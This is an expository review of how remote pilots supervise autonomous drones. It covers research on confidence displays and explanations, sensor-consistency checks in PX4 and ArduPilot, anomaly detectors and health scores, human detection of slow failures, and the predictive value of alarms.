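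The most detailed numbers come from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), a University of Western Australia study in which 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions. They had up to 25 seconds per mission to choose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. A decision aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. The screen showed little of the aid's reasoning in half the missions, while in the other half bar charts showed how it had scored each vehicle and which factors, such as rain, it had included.

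Among students who saw no confidence information, the charts raised the share of good advice they accepted from 85% to 91%, but the share of bad advice they rejected barely changed, from 72% to 73%. Their overall accuracy rose from about 82% to between 86% and 87%. Students had scored 82% to 84% in practice missions without any aid, so the aid seems to have helped only when students could see its reasoning.

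*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of the group's experiments and found the same pattern. Greater transparency helped people accept good advice but did not help them reject bad advice. However, the systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes a study in which both improved. And in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people told in advance that the aid was less reliable rejected more bad advice when they could see its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning did not have that effect when they knew the aid was highly reliable. Drone software is usually right, so seeing its reasoning may not help pilots reject its bad advice.

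The best-known result in favour of confidence displays comes from crewed aircraft. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect ice on the aircraft and respond to it. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall, and the others saw a confidence reading that changed during the flight. The pilots who saw this reading had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the system's accuracy better.

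### Why the results differ

What each experiment measured explains much of the conflict. Explanations tend to make people agree with the machine. In the Australian task the aid was right three times out of four, so more agreement meant better decisions. Three of the five Notre Dame recordings contained a false report, so agreement counted against the participants.

Suppose a drone makes 100 reports, 90 of them correct. If an explanation has the same effect as the Australian charts, the pilot accepts five or six more of the correct reports, which avoids some needless interventions. But the pilot still accepts about three of the ten wrong reports. If one of those is a report that the drone is clear of the trees, the drone could hit them, even though the pilot's average accuracy has improved.

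Practice and feedback probably matter too. The Australian students learned after every mission whether the aid had been right, and the instructor pilots could feel or see how the simulated aircraft responded. The online participants in the Notre Dame study watched one short recording and received no feedback. They also sometimes had to follow two events at once, whereas the students made one decision at a time.

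The explanations also differed in how easily people could check them. When the Australian aid overlooked rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart but still on the map. A "person detected" label gives people only the claim itself to compare with the video. People may still miss errors they could check, since the students rejected almost no more bad advice with the charts than without them.

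### When a confidence figure means something

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches the success rate. Of the actions the software rates at 90%, about nine in ten should succeed. If only seven in ten do, the software is overconfident, and a pilot who relies on the figure will check too little.

Pilots cannot judge from a few flights whether a displayed confidence figure is accurate. Software that shows 90% confidence but really succeeds 70% of the time has about a one in seven chance of succeeding in at least nine of ten attempts. Over 100 attempts the difference is clear, because software that really succeeds 90% of the time would almost always succeed between 84 and 96 times. The developer therefore has to check calibration with many tests, in conditions like those of the flight. A figure calibrated over flat farmland may be far too high in a wooded valley.

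A confidence figure is useful only if it falls when the software is more likely to be wrong. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. An aid that is right 75% of the time could display "75%" on every occasion and be perfectly calibrated, but the pilot couldn't tell from it which recommendations to doubt. The comparison group in the icing experiment had a figure of this kind.

Tatasciore and colleagues gave 67 of their students an aid that marked each recommendation as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students knew that these labels meant 90% and 60%, which matched how often the recommendations were right. Yet they did no better overall than students without labels. When confidence was lower, they rejected more of the bad advice (74%, compared with 64% when it was higher), but they also accepted less of the good advice (87%, compared with 91%).

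They could have done better by accepting every high-confidence recommendation and deciding the rest themselves. If they had made those remaining decisions at the accuracy they had shown in practice, they would have been right 86% or 87% of the time overall, compared with about 83% when they had the labels but not the charts.

The opposite rule, rejecting everything marked as doubtful, would have been right on only 40% of the doubtful missions. Tatasciore and colleagues report that pilots in the icing experiment commonly said they rejected low-confidence advice as a matter of course, even though some of it was correct. For a drone pilot, a low confidence figure is a better reason to check the video or the laser altitude than to take over.

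Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence figures in a simulated task where people steered a ship away from a collision. An explanation before the task began did seem to help. In one of their experiments, 72 students learned which factors the aid used, including the rule that a ship should pass behind the other. They followed its advice more often, and steered more safely, than people in an earlier study. But the aid itself had changed between the two studies, so the instructions may not explain all of the difference. If the finding holds for drones, telling a pilot before take-off that the software ignores tree height could help more than displaying a confidence percentage during the flight.

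### How a drone can estimate its own chances

A confidence figure can refer to one detection, such as a person in the video, or to a whole task. The software can estimate its confidence in a task by simulating the rest of the flight many times with slightly different winds and sensor errors. If 940 of 1,000 simulated flights finish the search with enough battery, the software displays 94%.

Such a figure goes out of date as conditions change. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a robot that continually compares what it observes with what its model predicted. It uses a quick statistical test to check whether the difference is large enough to justify a new assessment. If the search drone's model predicted a ground speed of 8 metres a second but a headwind holds it to 5, the software would run the simulations again, and the 94%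 might fall to 60%.

The drone reassesses its confidence only when a problem produces a mismatch between what it expected and what it observes. A slow drift in the position estimate doesn't trigger a new assessment, because the drone still appears to be on its planned line. An unmapped wood is also missing from every simulated flight. In both cases, the drone could report 94% confidence while heading for a tree.

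People respond to a robot's reports of its own ability. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), participants supervised a robot crossing a simulated grid. They tended to choose the level of autonomy that suited the robot's reported ability, and they abandoned more attempts when they had a report. This is good if the report is accurate, but a misleading report could presumably influence them just as much.

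*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) presents a method for breaking a machine's confidence into separate factors. It also discusses another experiment with a simulated delivery robot, in which reports on the robot's confidence increased people's trust only slightly. The paper suggests that people were judging the robot by its real ability rather than trusting it merely because it produced reports, but the small effect could also mean that the reports mattered little to them.

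### Several figures with a shared cause

Breaking confidence down has an obvious attraction, because the pilot can see which part of the system is weak. But separate figures are easy to misread. Suppose the ground station displays three of them beside the marker for a missing hiker:

- 90% that the figure in the video is a person;
- 90% that the position estimate is within 5 metres;
- 90% that the terrain model is within 2 metres.

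The pilot can rely on the marker only if all three are true. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. So even though each figure looks reassuring on its own, there is more than a one in four chance that at least one of the three is false.

Now suppose the errors are linked. At one site in 20, the drone is over a steep, wooded gully where satellite signals bounce off the walls, branches make a log look like a person, and the terrain model misses the bottom of the slope. All three figures are wrong there. At the other sites, the errors are independent and just common enough that each figure is still right at 90% of sites overall. The chance all three are right rises to 81%, so the average marker is better. But the chance all three are wrong rises from one in 1,000 to one in 20.

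Each figure is still perfectly calibrated over all the sites, but the screen doesn't show the link between them. A pilot who treats the three figures as independent confirmation of each other will be misled most in the gully, where the drone is also closest to the ground.

One confidence figure can also depend on another without the display showing it. The software looks up the terrain height at the drone's estimated position. If that estimate is off on a steep slope, the height will be wrong even if the terrain model is accurate at every point, and the terrain figure will still read 90%.

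A single figure for the question that matters, such as the chance that the true clearance is above 10 metres, would help the pilot more. To calculate it, the software has to combine the errors and allow for their shared causes. That takes more testing than calibrating each sensor separately, because the developer has to fly the drone in enough places where the sensors perform badly to learn which errors occur together.

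### When to show an explanation

The Notre Dame design gave details only when the drone's confidence was low. This reduces clutter, but it fails when the software is confident and wrong. In recording 3, the drone reported mist that wasn't there, but its confidence was rated high, so the screen left out the detailed explanation and the video frames that might have exposed the mistake.

Letting people choose how much of the aid's reasoning to see does not seem to solve the problem. In two new experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), participants made this choice on each mission. They asked for the fuller version 41% of the time, mainly when a mission looked difficult, and their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. Telling them that a mistake would cost them more money did not make them ask for the fuller version more often.

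Wrong explanations can also make people distrust a machine that is working well. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes a study in which self-driving cars drove identically but gave explanations with varying numbers of errors. The more errors the explanations contained, the less confidence people had in the driving. A pilot might likewise take over unnecessarily from a drone that descends correctly but gives the wrong reason.

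Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend giving priority to actions that are uncertain or could endanger the mission, and limiting an explanation to about four pieces of information, roughly the number their participants could report correctly. They also suggest that an explanation should prompt the pilot to inspect the video, which they expect to work better than a confidence score. Nguyen and colleagues similarly propose displays that require people to stop and think before accepting an answer, but neither team has tested its idea.

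Such tests would have to measure whether pilots catch errors, because ratings alone can mislead. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), people who used an AI assistant to sort casualties from drone video reported a lower workload and high trust in the assistant, but high trust is good only if the assistant deserves it. Field evidence from working pilots is even scarcer. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) observed certified pilots on scheduled test flights between hospitals and other approved sites in New York State. It found few differences in situational awareness as autonomy increased, perhaps because there were so few pilots, and it did not test explanations.

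## Signs of degradation in the drone's data and flight path

A propeller can work loose without changing any confidence figure on the screen. Other readings may still show the problem, because the drone shakes more, one motor works harder than the rest and the battery drains faster. A pilot who knows their normal values may be able to land before the propeller comes off.

*UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) distinguishes faults, anomalies and failures. A fault is a defect, such as a loose propeller. An anomaly is unexpected behaviour, such as shaking. A failure is the loss of a function, such as controlled flight. An anomaly does not always lead to a failure, and the same anomaly can have a harmless cause.

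### What the readings may mean

| Sign | Possible problem | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rising HDOP | The position estimate is becoming less accurate | The drone is briefly behind a hill or under trees |
| Sensors disagree | A sensor or the position estimate is wrong | A short-lived signal reflection |
| More vibration | Damaged propeller, loose screw, worn motor | Take-off, landing, rough air |
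| Uneven motor output | Failing motor or damaged propeller | Off-centre load, steady wind |
| Voltage sag | Worn battery, or a motor drawing too much current | Hard climb, heavy load, cold battery |
| Lost packets | The radio link is close to failing | The drone's own body is blocking the antenna |
| Hesitant or oscillating flight | The software cannot settle on a path, or the controls are badly tuned | Gusts, or a deliberate look around an obstacle |

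According to ArduPilot's *Diagnosing some common problems using Logs*, an HDOP below 1.5 is very good, a value above 2 may mean a poor position estimate, and fewer than 12 satellites is a bad sign. PX4, another widely used open-source autopilot, accepts data from as few as six satellites if its other quality checks pass. A drone can therefore keep navigating by satellite after reception has become poor enough to concern its pilot.

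Strong vibration can make a drone miscalculate its movement. ArduPilot's *Vibration Failsafe* explains that vibration above about 60 m/s² can exceed what the accelerometers can measure. The software then cannot calculate the drone's climb rate accurately, and in severe cases the drone climbs rapidly. This could also explain why a search drone rises over level grass.

Kabaoglu and Sariel warn that a voltage drop may also restart the autopilot or the satellite receiver in mid-flight. In one of their recorded flights, the drone sank even though its thrust was increasing, which pointed to a mechanical or electrical problem. At the same time, the current spiked and the motors reached their limits.

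Lost messages are easy to miss on the map. If a drone sends ten position messages a second and 30% go missing, seven still arrive and the icon moves smoothly. Even with 90% missing, about one a second gets through, so the percentage of lost messages gives a much earlier warning than a frozen icon. Losses also make the other readings less reliable, because a short peak in vibration may fall in a gap.

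### Why the trend can matter more than the value

A reading that is normal for one drone may be a warning for another, so the best comparison is usually with the same drone's earlier flights. Suppose one drone always vibrates at 25 m/s², while a second goes from 10 to 20 during a single flight. The second has the lower reading but is more likely to have something coming loose. PX4's guide gives no maximum for its vibration measures because its developers have too little data to set one.

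The pilot can also use a trend to estimate how much time is left before a reading reaches its limit. If HDOP is 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 on three successive passes, at that rate it will reach the example limit of 2 during the second pass from now, and the pilot can climb before then. But if HDOP rises at the valley wall and falls again on every pass, the terrain is probably the cause.

The pilot has to compare voltage sag readings taken at similar current, because sag is roughly the current multiplied by the battery's internal resistance. At 20 amps and 0.04 ohms, the sag is 0.8 volts. A hard climb that draws 40 amps doubles it to 1.6 volts, which is normal. If the sag reaches 1.6 volts in level flight at 20 amps, the resistance has doubled and the battery may not be able to power the next climb.

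Gradual problems seem to be common. *TGTV* (2026), which presents a system for detecting anomalies in flight data, states that the vast majority of drone faults do not happen instantly. Software can look for the early stages of a fault by predicting how the drone should move and checking whether the prediction errors grow.

*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) describes a test of an early-warning program on a simulated PX4 drone. The program ran outside the autopilot and used only ordinary telemetry. It predicted the drone's next position, speed and attitude from the current ones and the motor commands. It then averaged the prediction errors over a short period and gave a warning when the average rose 2.5 standard deviations above its normal level.

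When the team added a slowly growing error to the motion sensors, the program gave a warning after about 12 seconds. A detector based on the autopilot's own error checks took about 40 seconds, and by then the drone was visibly off course. When the team disturbed the timing of the control software instead, the program gave a warning after about 8 seconds.

These were simulated attacks on a drone flying a simple square, so the times may not carry over to a real flight with gusts and missing packets. The method would probably also miss a slow satellite drift, because it compares the drone's estimate with a prediction based on the previous estimate.

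### How PX4 checks whether its sensors agree

PX4's navigation filter uses the motion sensors to predict where the drone should be, then compares the prediction with satellite positions, air pressure and other measurements. To decide whether to accept a measurement, it calculates a test ratio, which can be written as

r = (d/gσ)²

where d is the difference between the measurement and the prediction, σ is the standard deviation expected for that difference, and g is the gate, the number of standard deviations the filter will tolerate. The filter accepts the measurement if r is below 1 and rejects it if r is above 1.

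The expected difference, σ, depends on the uncertainty of both the measurement and the prediction. PX4 gives 0.8 metres as a typical horizontal error for a satellite receiver. If the prediction is uncertain by 0.6 metres, σ is √(0.8² + 0.6²), or 1 metre. With a gate of five, a 4-metre disagreement gives (4/5)² = 0.64, which is below the limit of 1, so the filter accepts the satellite position. It would start rejecting positions when the disagreement reached 5 metres.

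A value of 0.64 passes the test but is higher than normal. According to PX4's guide, ratios should stay below 0.5 in ordinary flight, apart from occasional spikes, and ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* lists values below 0.3 as typical for good sensors. If the errors followed a bell curve, a difference of four standard deviations would occur about once in 16,000 readings. Large errors are more common than that in real satellite data, but a ratio that stays around 0.64 still deserves the pilot's attention.

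The ratio can also fall without the sensors agreeing any better. If poor reception raises σ to 2 metres, the same 4-metre disagreement gives (4/10)² = 0.16. The position is now more uncertain, so the filter accepts a larger difference.

### Why a slow satellite error passes the check

Whenever the filter accepts a satellite position, it moves its own estimate part of the way towards it. Suppose it closes a tenth of the gap each time and receives five positions a second. (PX4 adjusts this fraction continually and also uses satellite speed, so this is a simplification.)

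If the satellite position drifts by 0.1 metres a second, it moves 2 centimetres between readings. The gap between the satellite position and the estimate grows until the correction at each reading, a tenth of the gap, also equals 2 centimetres. The gap then stays at about 20 centimetres, which gives a test ratio of (0.2/5)², or 0.0016. After a minute, the estimate is almost 6 metres wrong, but the check shows nearly perfect agreement because the estimate has followed the satellite error.

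If the same 6-metre error appeared all at once, the ratio would be (6/5)² = 1.44 and the filter would reject the reading. The check therefore catches sudden errors much better than slow ones. PX4 can run several copies of the filter with different motion sensors and compasses, then choose the most consistent copy. This helps when a motion sensor fails, but not when satellite positioning drifts, because PX4 uses only one satellite receiver at a time.

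If the drone keeps rejecting satellite readings and has no other source of position, PX4 by default resets the position estimate to the satellite position. On a graph, the ratio rises above 1 and then drops, which looks like a recovery even if the drone has just adopted a false position. An alternative setting avoids these resets while another source of position or speed is available, such as a downward camera that measures movement over the ground.

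The filter can also reject a correct measurement, so a high ratio shows that two sources differ but not which one is wrong. In one flight recorded by Kabaoglu and Sariel, both the thrust and a distance sensor showed that the drone's height was changing, but the filter treated the change as an outlier and kept its height estimate the same.

PX4's guide describes how different problems tend to affect the ratios:

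| Problem | Typical pattern |
|---|---|
| Strong vibration | Height and horizontal ratios both rise, while the compass ratio hardly changes |
| Gyroscope error | Horizontal ratios rise, often with the compass ratio, while height is usually normal |
| Wrong heading | The speed ratio rises quickly when the drone starts moving |
| Poor satellite signal | The ratios rise along with the receiver's own estimate of its speed error |
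| No satellite data | The satellite ratios go flat |

The last pattern is easy to misread because a steady line can look healthy. The guide explains how to plot these figures from the flight log, so they are most useful for deciding whether the drone should fly again. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes similar figures that the pilot can watch live.

ArduPilot also acts on these figures, triggering a failsafe when at least two of those for compass, position and speed stay above a set threshold for one second. Requiring two prevents a single false reading from interrupting a flight, but it can delay action when a single high figure reflects a real problem. *GPS Glitch is not resulting in EKF failsafe*, a post on ArduPilot's forum, describes sudden changes in HDOP and the number of satellites on a six-rotor drone. The speed figure crossed the threshold of 0.8, but the position figure did not,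 so the failsafe never triggered. The operator recovered the drone by switching modes manually. This is only one user's account, but it shows how a pilot can notice a problem that the software is not set to act on.

### When the drone hesitates

A drone with healthy sensors and motors can still fly unsafely because its software cannot decide where to go. It may turn left, turn back and then turn left again in front of the same gap. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) calls this decision uncertainty and tests whether it gives warning of danger.

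They ran over 5,000 simulated flights with PX4 and its obstacle-avoidance software. Another program repeatedly moved, resized and rotated boxes in the drone's path to make the route harder. It ran each layout nine or ten times, because the same drone could take a different path on each attempt.

Three of the researchers independently labelled 731 of the flights, and the majority decided each label. They called a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or within 3 metres on a path that looked likely to end in a collision. They called a flight uncertain if part of the path was erratic or indecisive, but did not count a few turns to look around.

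The team then built a detector called Superialist. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then approximately reconstructs it. The team trained it on five-second stretches of heading commands from flights that stayed well clear of obstacles. It learned to reconstruct ordinary turning accurately, so a large reconstruction error suggests unusual behaviour.

The detector uses only heading because the simulated drone had a single forward-facing camera and had to turn to see around it. Normal turns at waypoints also caused brief errors, so Superialist averages four overlapping stretches, 12.5 seconds of flight in total, before deciding whether to give a warning.

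The researchers used both labels to score how well its warnings identified uncertain flights and how well they predicted unsafe ones. They used two sets of test flights, the first with more varied obstacle layouts.

| Result | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights that showed uncertainty | 64% | 89% |
| Uncertain flights that were unsafe | 50% | 74% |
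| Warnings that correctly identified uncertainty | 90% | 96% |
| Uncertain flights detected | 84% | 93% |
| Warnings on flights that proved unsafe | 43% | 74% |
| Unsafe flights detected | 52% | 87% |

Superialist detected hesitation well, but hesitation was only a moderate predictor of danger. Of the 198 flights labelled uncertain, 59 were safe because the drone eventually found a way through. A better detector of hesitation would not remove these false warnings. The team had also chosen difficult layouts, and 22% of all the labelled flights were unsafe. In ordinary flying, where danger is much rarer, a larger share of the warnings would probably be false.

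Of the 163 unsafe flights, 24 showed no clear hesitation. In the examples the team describes, the drone adjusted its direction, chose a route without wavering and flew too close to a box. A pilot who waits for erratic movement would get no warning that such a flight was unsafe.

On average, the first warning came about 46 seconds before the drone entered the critical zone, which is within 1 metre of an obstacle. The drone was only about 3.6 metres from the obstacle when the warning came, but it took that long to enter the zone because it was hesitating. In one flight, the first warning came about 90 seconds after take-off, and the drone did not enter the unsafe area until about 300 seconds. Such long delays raise the average, so the warning time in other flights must have been much shorter.

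A search drone flying at 8 metres a second covers 3.6 metres in less than half a second. If it doesn't detect a tree, the tree won't make it hesitate, so its heading would give the pilot no warning, let alone 46 seconds.

The simulations had no wind, and the boxes did not move. Gusts may make a real drone turn repeatedly, and a moving obstacle could leave less time between the first hesitation and a collision. Heading may also be a poor signal for a drone with cameras on every side, because it doesn't need to turn to view its surroundings. Khatiri and colleagues had not yet tested Superialist on real flights, and suggested combining it with speed and information from inside the avoidance software.

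### Combining the signs into a health score

A monitor that watches one signal is simple, and its warnings are easy to understand, but it misses problems that affect other signals. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, proposed combining several, much as a hospital combines pulse, temperature and blood pressure into one score. They chose five "vitals" for a wheeled robot:

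- how quickly it approaches its goal;
- how sharply it jolts;
- whether two estimates of its position are moving apart;
- whether it has stopped or is going too fast;
- how noisy its laser scanner is.

They converted each vital into a number from 0 to 1, which they called the probability that the robot was "suffering". For example, the number for diverging position estimates rises by 0.2 for each second the divergence continues and reaches 1 after five seconds. They then combined the numbers into a single health score.

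In 150 simulated trials, the robot crossed areas with different amounts of rough ground and laser noise. Trials with lower average health tended to have longer journeys, with a rank correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfectly reversed order). In 42 trials with a real robot, the correlation was −0.77. That robot had no motion sensor to measure jolting, so its health score used only the other four vitals.

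These correlations are partly built in, because a robot that stops or makes no progress towards its goal will have worse vitals and also take longer to arrive. The team compared average health over each whole trial with the time taken, so the results do not show how early the score would warn of a failure. The score did fall sharply in some trials when the real robot got stuck, so an operator could at least use it to identify which robot needed help.

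A more serious problem is that the formula can rate a badly degraded robot as healthy. It calculates health by adding up p log p over time, where p is the combined probability of suffering. This quantity is zero when p is 0, lowest when p is about 0.37, and zero again when p is 1. If p is the average of the five vitals, health is close to its lowest when two vitals are at their worst and the rest are normal, but returns to the value for a perfect robot when all five are at their worst. The trials evidently did not push the robot that far, but a drone pilot would need a score that keeps falling as the drone's condition worsens.

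Averaging can also hide a single dangerous sign. Suppose a drone has five vitals and one motor is about to fail, so one vital is at 1 and the others are at 0.05. The average is 0.24, the same as if all five were mildly elevated at 0.24. The pilot should land at once in the first case but could probably finish the pass in the second. A display that also showed the worst vital would make the difference clear.

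Later projects have adapted the idea, but mostly for robots on the ground. *Robot Health Indicator* (2023) turns the score into a visual cue to help people decide when to change how much control the robot has. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024) uses four vitals, including changes in heading and in the voltage commanded to the motors. In *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) reuse the laser-noise measure in a score that also covers radiation, hazard signs and traces of people. A high score means the surroundings need the operator's attention, even if the robot is working perfectly.

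### What real flight data adds

Averaging separate scores can miss a contradiction between readings that each look normal alone. Kabaoglu and Sariel give the example of a drone that gains height while its thrust falls. Their dataset contains 1,396 real PX4 flights, totaling 52 hours, with problems that arose naturally. Experts looked for contradictions between the recorded signals and for differences between the drone's real and estimated movement, and marked about 5% of the flight time as anomalous.

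Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used these flights to train a detector that can learn such combinations in *AeroTSBoost*. The detector summarises 87 telemetry signals over 9.6 seconds, including their averages, spread and change over time, and feeds the results into a large set of decision trees. On flights not used in training, it scored 0.64 for average precision, compared with 0.22 for an autoencoder. Average precision measures how well a detector's rankings separate anomalous stretches from normal ones, and a perfect score is 1.

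This is consistent with Superialist's better results with an autoencoder. Superialist monitored one clean signal for one kind of behaviour in simulation, while Wei and colleagues looked for many kinds of problem in noisy recordings. The detector Wei and colleagues used also learned from labelled anomalies, which the autoencoder did not use.

Motor and control signals contributed most to the detector's decisions, at 34%, followed by the sensor-agreement figures and related data at 17%. This supports checking both whether the drone responds to commands as expected and whether its sensors agree.

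Tracking trends improved the detector only slightly. In a test on later parts of the same flights, the full detector scored 0.752, compared with 0.732 without the measures of moment-to-moment change and 0.748 with simple summary statistics alone. But a 9.6-second stretch is too short to reveal a battery that weakens over ten minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about the slower trends a pilot might notice.

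The detector is also better at recognising a problem than at predicting one. Wei and colleagues counted a stretch of data as anomalous if a problem occurred during it or within the next 1.2 seconds. They worked with complete recordings and filled gaps using later data, which would not yet be available during a flight.

The detector's performance varied widely between types of problem. On unseen flights, it scored 0.66 for errors in position data from sources such as cameras and laser scanners, 0.41 for mechanical and electrical problems, 0.26 for satellite position errors and 0.10 for altitude errors. The tests contained few examples of each, and most of the flights were indoors, with satellite data for less than five of the 52 hours. More outdoor flights might improve the results, but the detector was worst at recognising the errors most likely to bring a search drone too close to a hillside.

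## How well people notice slow failures, and what alarms add

Software misses many slow faults, so the pilot may have to notice them unaided. But people are much worse at noticing gradual changes than sudden ones, and they may stop responding to an alarm that is often wrong.

### Why slow changes go unnoticed

Suppose one of the search drone's motors is wearing out, and the current drawn in level flight climbs from 20 amps to 26 over ten minutes. A pilot who glances at the readout every ten seconds sees an average change of 0.1 amps between glances, far less than a gust causes. If the current jumped by 6 amps at once, the pilot would see it at the next glance.

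To catch the slow rise, the pilot has to compare the reading with its value at the start of the flight, which is hard to remember accurately. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, describe detection as comparing what a person observes with a mental picture of normal behaviour. In their account, evidence of a fault builds up over time, but the picture of normal also shifts towards the faulty behaviour, so the difference between observed and expected behaviour shrinks. A pilot who misses the early signs may therefore come to see 24 amps as ordinary and become less likely to notice the fault later. This explanation is theory, and the faults in their experiment lasted six seconds at most, too short to test it over minutes.

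Cockpit simulator experiments show how much the speed of a failure matters. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews a 1997 experiment in which 24 pilots faced four kinds of malfunction.

| Malfunction | Time to respond or recognise it |
|---|---|
| Aircraft suddenly rolls at 12 to 15 degrees a second | 1.1 to 4.9 seconds |
| Aircraft suddenly pitches down | 3.6 to 15.8 seconds |
| Aircraft pitches slowly, at 0.2 degrees a second | 0.3 to 73.7 seconds |
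| Attitude indicator drifts slowly | 12.7 to 263 seconds |

The fastest pilot noticed the indicator drifting within 13 seconds, while the slowest took over four minutes. A drone flying at 8 metres a second would cover 2 kilometres in that time.

A failure that produces no movement can be even harder to notice. In a 1968 experiment that Gawron also reviews, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly drove the aircraft off course. They missed fewer failures when they had a caution light.

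Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, also declines on long flights. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) reviews studies in which attention declined after 20 minutes of driving and 35 minutes of a laboratory task. In the laboratory task, people became worse at deliberately directing their attention, but conspicuous events still caught it as well as before. If the same holds for drone pilots, a tired pilot would still notice a flashing warning but might stop checking the current.

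Evidence from simulated drones is mixed on whether people become less vigilant over time. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) concludes that declining vigilance may be a practical problem for people supervising several surveillance drones, but an FAA experiment found no decline. The Flight Safety Foundation (2012) reports that the flights in the FAA experiment lasted only about 40 minutes and the task was fairly simple, which may explain the result.

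### Steering compared with watching

Wickens and Kessel tested whether pilots who steer notice a fault sooner than pilots who watch, using five students from a flight-training course. The students either used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched a simulated autopilot do it. At random moments the controls changed so that the stick mainly set the cursor's acceleration instead of its speed. The students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change.

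The students responded considerably faster when they were steering. Wickens and Kessel describe them as only slightly less accurate in that mode, using a measure that accounts for false alarms. But the students' individual results from the sessions with no extra task average 48% of changes caught within six seconds when steering and 69% when watching.

Wickens and Kessel argue that a person who steers has to move the stick differently after the change and can feel the difference for the first second or two. The correction also shrinks the error on the screen, so anyone who misses the early sensation has less to see afterwards. A later experiment casts doubt on the first part of this explanation. Gawron reports that Kessel and Wickens removed the joystick's resistance, expecting this to weaken the sensation, but people detected changes just as well.

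Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether people notice problems sooner when steering or watching. In a 1969 experiment, people who watched took two to five times as long to notice a change as people who steered. But in a 1977 landing experiment, 15 professional pilots noticed failures more slowly when they were controlling the affected axis by hand, and they missed failures only in that condition. Landing by hand was demanding, which may have left them less attention for noticing failures.

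Wickens and Kessel suggest another reason, which matters more for drones. The failures in the landing research gradually pushed the aircraft off its path, and pilots could correct for that without changing how they handled the controls, so steering gave them no extra cue. A drone with a drifting position estimate is more like this case than like a joystick that suddenly behaves differently, so taking manual control may not help the pilot notice the drift.

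There is little direct evidence from drones. The FAA experiment used a simulated drone control station and had 32 participants, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Adding sound improved their responses to engine failures but not to failures in heading control. The engine failures also changed the engine noise, so the warning tone may not have caused the improvement. None of these experiments had a remote pilot watch a drone deteriorate over ten minutes, so any estimate of how long that pilot would take to notice is extrapolated from experiments with cockpits and joysticks.

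### What an alarm can get wrong

An alarm can sound when there is a problem (a hit), stay silent when there is a problem (a miss), sound when there is none (a false alarm), or correctly stay silent. The designer sets a threshold, the reading at which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms.

For a slow fault, the alarm threshold also determines how early the warning comes. If vibration starts at 20 m/s² and rises by 1 m/s² a minute, an alarm set at 30 m/s² sounds after 10 minutes and one set at 50 m/s² sounds after 30 minutes. The lower threshold gives the pilot 20 more minutes, but rough air may trigger the alarm on a healthy drone.

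Whether an alarm deserves belief depends on how common the problem is. Suppose 1 flight in 200 becomes unsafe, and an alarm catches 87% of those flights but also sounds on 5% of safe ones. Over 20,000 flights, the results would be:

| | Unsafe flights | Safe flights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 87 | 995 | 1,082 |
| No alarm | 13 | 18,905 | 18,918 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

Only 87 of the 1,082 alarms are followed by a real problem, so the alarm's predictive value is about 8%. In general,

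predictive value = hp/(hp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of flights that become unsafe, h the share of those that the alarm catches, and f the share of safe flights on which it sounds.

An alarm like this is still informative. When it sounds, the chance that the flight is unsafe rises from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 12, and when it doesn't, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,450. Whether a 1 in 12 chance justifies landing depends on the consequences of an unnecessary landing.

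However, pilots may find the alarm discouraging. A pilot who flies 500 times a year would hear it about 27 times, and about 25 of those alarms would be false. There is a 43% chance that the first ten would all be false. For half of its alarms to be correct at the same hit rate, the alarm could sound on only about 1 in 230 safe flights.

### Why test results do not carry over

A developer who tests an alarm on difficult flights will measure a much higher predictive value, which machine-learning papers call precision, than one who tests it on ordinary flights. Superialist, the detector of hesitant flying that Khatiri and colleagues built, had a precision of 43% on its first set of test flights and 74% on its second, although it gave false alarms on about 10% of the safe flights in both sets.

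Superialist's precision was lower in the first set partly because fewer flights there were unsafe (13.2%, compared with 25.5% in the second). The rest of the difference came from Superialist catching only 52% of the unsafe flights in the first set, compared with 87% in the second. If it had caught 87% in both, its precision in the first set would still have been only 56%. If only 1 flight in 200 were unsafe, a monitor that caught 87% of unsafe flights and raised false alarms on 10% of safe ones would have a precision of about 4%.

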